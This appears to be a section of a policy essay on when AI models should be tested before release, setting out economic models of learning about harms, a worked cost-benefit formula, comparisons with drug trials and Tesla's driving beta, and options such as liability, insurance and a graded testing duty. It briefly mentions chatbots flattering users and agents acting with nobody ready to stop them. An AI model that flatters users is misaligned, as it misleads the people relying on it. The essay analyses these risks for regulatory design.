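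The two versions lead to different remedies because each leaves out the problem that makes the other's remedy fail. Approval fails in the first version because developers choose how risky a product to design, and the second version leaves out that choice. Liability works in the first because developers and regulators share beliefs, but their beliefs differ in the second. A government facing both problems would probably want tests, approval and liability together, though neither version proves that this combination is best.

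The case for approval also rests partly on the assumption that the regulator is right about the odds, because Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs. A real regulator that was too fearful would block useful products. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability does better when developers know much more about the risks and the disagreement is small.

Another argument concerns harm that users do to themselves without noticing, such as relying on a chatbot until their own skills decline. Buyers who overlook such harm will pay the full price, so the developer has even less reason to hold the product back. Excessive flattery is similar, because the people it misleads may like the product more.

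### Gans's model of learning through use

The economist Joshua Gans questions whether a small test can reveal a harm. In the main model of his 2024 paper, *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible use that society allows. If society allows no use, it learns nothing about the harm, however long it waits.

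Suppose that full use brings a benefit of 1 unit per period, that a harmful product also causes 3 units of damage per period, and that people value the second period at 90% of the first. If nobody could learn anything, society should release the product only when the chance of harm, q, is below one third. If it can learn from full use and then withdraw a harmful product, release is worthwhile when

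1 − 3q + 0.9(1 − q) > 0

which holds for any q below about 49%. Society accepts a likely loss in the first period in return for information. (The January 2024 draft prints the general threshold with a minus sign where this sum requires a plus, so the 49% comes from the sum itself.)

The answer changes if society cannot withdraw the product, or if it can learn about the harm in a laboratory. The table shows how the chance to learn affects the best speed of release, compared with having no chance to learn.

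| How people discover harm | Society can withdraw the product | Society cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Faster | Slower if the product looks good at the outset; faster or unchanged if it looks bad |
| In a laboratory | No change | Slower if the product looks good at the outset; no change if it looks bad |

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption. Gans traces the difference to their assumption that society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

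Gans's model differs from that of Guerreiro and colleagues in how much a few users can reveal. In the 2026 version of the Guerreiro model, the chance of learning something is (n/K)<sup>α</sup>, where n is the number of beta users, K is the number needed for certainty, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when small tests are more informative. Gans's assumption corresponds to α = 1, with K equal to the whole population.

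| Assumption | Chance that a release to 1% of people reveals the harm |
|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023 version | 100% |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026 version, with α = 0.5 and K equal to the whole population | 10% |
| Gans | 1% |

Either view can be right, depending on the harm. Even 1% of users may hold enough conversations to expose a rare fault in the model's answers, if somebody notices it. Gans's view fits harms that emerge as society adapts. For example, AI might demotivate students at first by making assessment harder, then help them through new ways of learning. A short trial would show only the first effect.

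*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments, to find harms while people can still limit the damage, rather than giving everyone every product at once. Gans's model gives the least support to early release of downloadable weights, because nobody can withdraw them. In the 2026 Guerreiro model, a beta isn't useful in that case either, and the regulator permits or forbids the release at the outset.

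### When a test is worth the delay

A test is worth its delay when

p × d × H > the cost of waiting

where p is the chance that the model has a serious fault, d is the chance that the test finds it, and H is the harm avoided if it does. The numbers below are purely illustrative. Let p be 5%, d be 50% and H be $10 billion, so the test avoids $250 million of expected harm. It takes three weeks and costs $5 million to run. Each day of delay costs users and the developer $10 million in lost benefits, which brings the total cost to $215 million.

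| Release | Expected harm avoided | Cost of waiting, including the test | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $250 million | $215 million | Yes, narrowly |
| Everyone, with a test that finds only 20% of faults | $100 million | $215 million | No |
| 1% of users, with harm in proportion | $2.5 million | $7.1 million | No |
| 1% of users, any one of whom could cause the full harm | $250 million | $7.1 million | Yes, easily |

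Limiting the release to 1% of users by itself changes the answer little, because it reduces the harm and the lost benefits by the same proportion. The third row fails only because the test still costs $5 million. The fourth row differs because the harm no longer depends on the number of users. Flattery and bad tax advice do more damage as more people use a model, but a single skilled criminal with access to a powerful hacking model could do enormous damage during a small beta.

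Whether testing should come before the beta depends on how much harm a beta user could cause. A developer could test while 1% of users tried the model, and finish before the general launch. Requiring the full test before the beta would delay both releases by three weeks, at a cost of $210 million, and prevent at most $2.5 million of expected harm from ordinary faults. If one beta user could cause the full harm, testing first would prevent up to $250 million of expected harm, which is more than the delay would cost.

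The developer may decide differently if it weighs only its own gains and losses. If it would bear only 10% of the harm, the test before a full release saves it $25 million. If it earns $4 million of each day's benefits, waiting costs it $84 million and the test another $5 million, so it would skip a test that society should want.

These results depend heavily on the inputs. The test in the first row is worthwhile only if it finds at least 43% of serious faults. If the model helped defenders so much that each day of delay cost $20 million, the test would no longer be worthwhile. Nobody has reliable figures for p or H for a catastrophe, so a legislator can use the formula to see which facts matter but not to calculate the right number of days.

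### Drug trials

Drug regulation requires safety testing before even the smallest release. In the United States, a company must send the Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and animal results and a trial plan before it first gives a new drug to people. It may begin the trial after 30 days unless the agency objects. The first trial phase usually involves 20 to 100 people, the second up to a few hundred, and the third roughly 300 to 3,000. The company then needs the agency's approval before selling the drug.

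The sequence of drug trials resembles the one in the 2026 Guerreiro model, but it depends on features that AI lacks. Unlike a general-purpose model, a drug is a fixed substance for a particular illness, and researchers can compare patients who take it with similar patients who don't. The full sequence also takes years, by which time an AI model would be obsolete.

Small trials also protect the public better in medicine than in AI. A dangerous drug given to 20 volunteers mainly harms those volunteers, who agreed to take part, but 20 people with a powerful hacking model could harm millions of others. AI developers do have the advantage of scale, because a beta can cover millions of conversations and so reveal rarer problems than a drug trial can. A side effect that none of 3,000 trial patients suffers could still affect up to about 1 in 1,000 people.

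### Tesla's driving beta

Tesla did nearly the opposite. In October 2020 it gave a small group of customers a beta of its Full Self-Driving software, which drivers had to supervise constantly. By late 2022 it had offered the beta to everyone in North America who had bought the feature. The cars sent back driving data that helped Tesla improve the software. American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, so Tesla needed no federal approval for the trial. In February 2023, after the road safety regulator raised concerns, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because the software could break traffic rules at junctions, for instance by not stopping fully at stop signs. The fix was a software update.

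Tesla's case closely resembles an AI beta. Customers tested an unfinished product that improved with their data, and pedestrians and other drivers shared the risk without being asked. Regulators could act afterwards because crashes leave physical evidence and Tesla could update every car.

A chatbot's failures are often harder to see than a car's, and an AI agent may take thousands of actions with nobody ready to stop it. But most chatbot mistakes are much less dangerous than a car crossing a junction at the wrong moment. The comparison with cars is therefore a weak argument for testing every chatbot as strictly as a car, but a better one for testing agents that can act on other people's systems.

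### Liability, insurance and publication

Liability could replace a testing duty or reinforce one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, with government power to block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. Under a duty of care, a court could ask after an accident whether a careful company would have run the test that the developer skipped.

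Liability can also slow innovation. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability. People who oppose testing because it slows innovation therefore cannot assume that liability would slow it less.

Compulsory insurance would turn a possible future claim into a premium that the developer pays now. An insurer could charge less for a well-tested model, or refuse to cover an untested one. This would help with the optimistic developers in the 2026 Guerreiro model, because the premium would depend on the insurer's view of the risk. But Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI from corporate policies. Insurers also have little experience of AI losses on which to base premiums, and no insurer could cover an unlimited catastrophe.

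Publication alone is cheaper and delays releases less. California's SB 53 mostly takes this approach, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how the state puts the law into practice will affect AI governance around the world. Published results help most when users bear the harm, since they can avoid a model that gives bad medical advice. Publication does little for the victim of a cyberattack, who can't choose the attacker's model.

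### A duty graded by reach and ability

A graded duty would demand more testing as a model became more capable or reached more people. OpenAI has asked Congress for something similar. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, describes a request for compulsory rules based on capability, with independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must go through before deployment. Applied to the calculation above, a graded duty might look like this:

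| What the model can do | Before vetted users get access | Before a public beta | Before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that would let one user cause large-scale harm | Short screening test | Short screening test, with the full test during the beta | Full test |
| One user could cause large-scale harm | Full test, plus a check on access and security | Determined attempts to break the safeguards | Full test of versions with the safeguards removed, and outside approval |

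A graded duty would address several of the objections. Small developers with modest models would pay only for screening, most betas could begin quickly, and the longest delays would apply to the models that could do the most damage. The requirements in the top row could also cover internal use at little cost.

Deciding which row applies is the hard part. The developer has to measure a model's abilities before the first release, so even the lightest duty requires a competent screening test. If the developer also chose the grade, it would have the same reason to avoid the higher grade as Anthropic had under its old policy. An outside evaluator could instead set the grade from the screening results. The number of users would also be a poor measure of reach, because a few companies can use a model heavily through automated agents.
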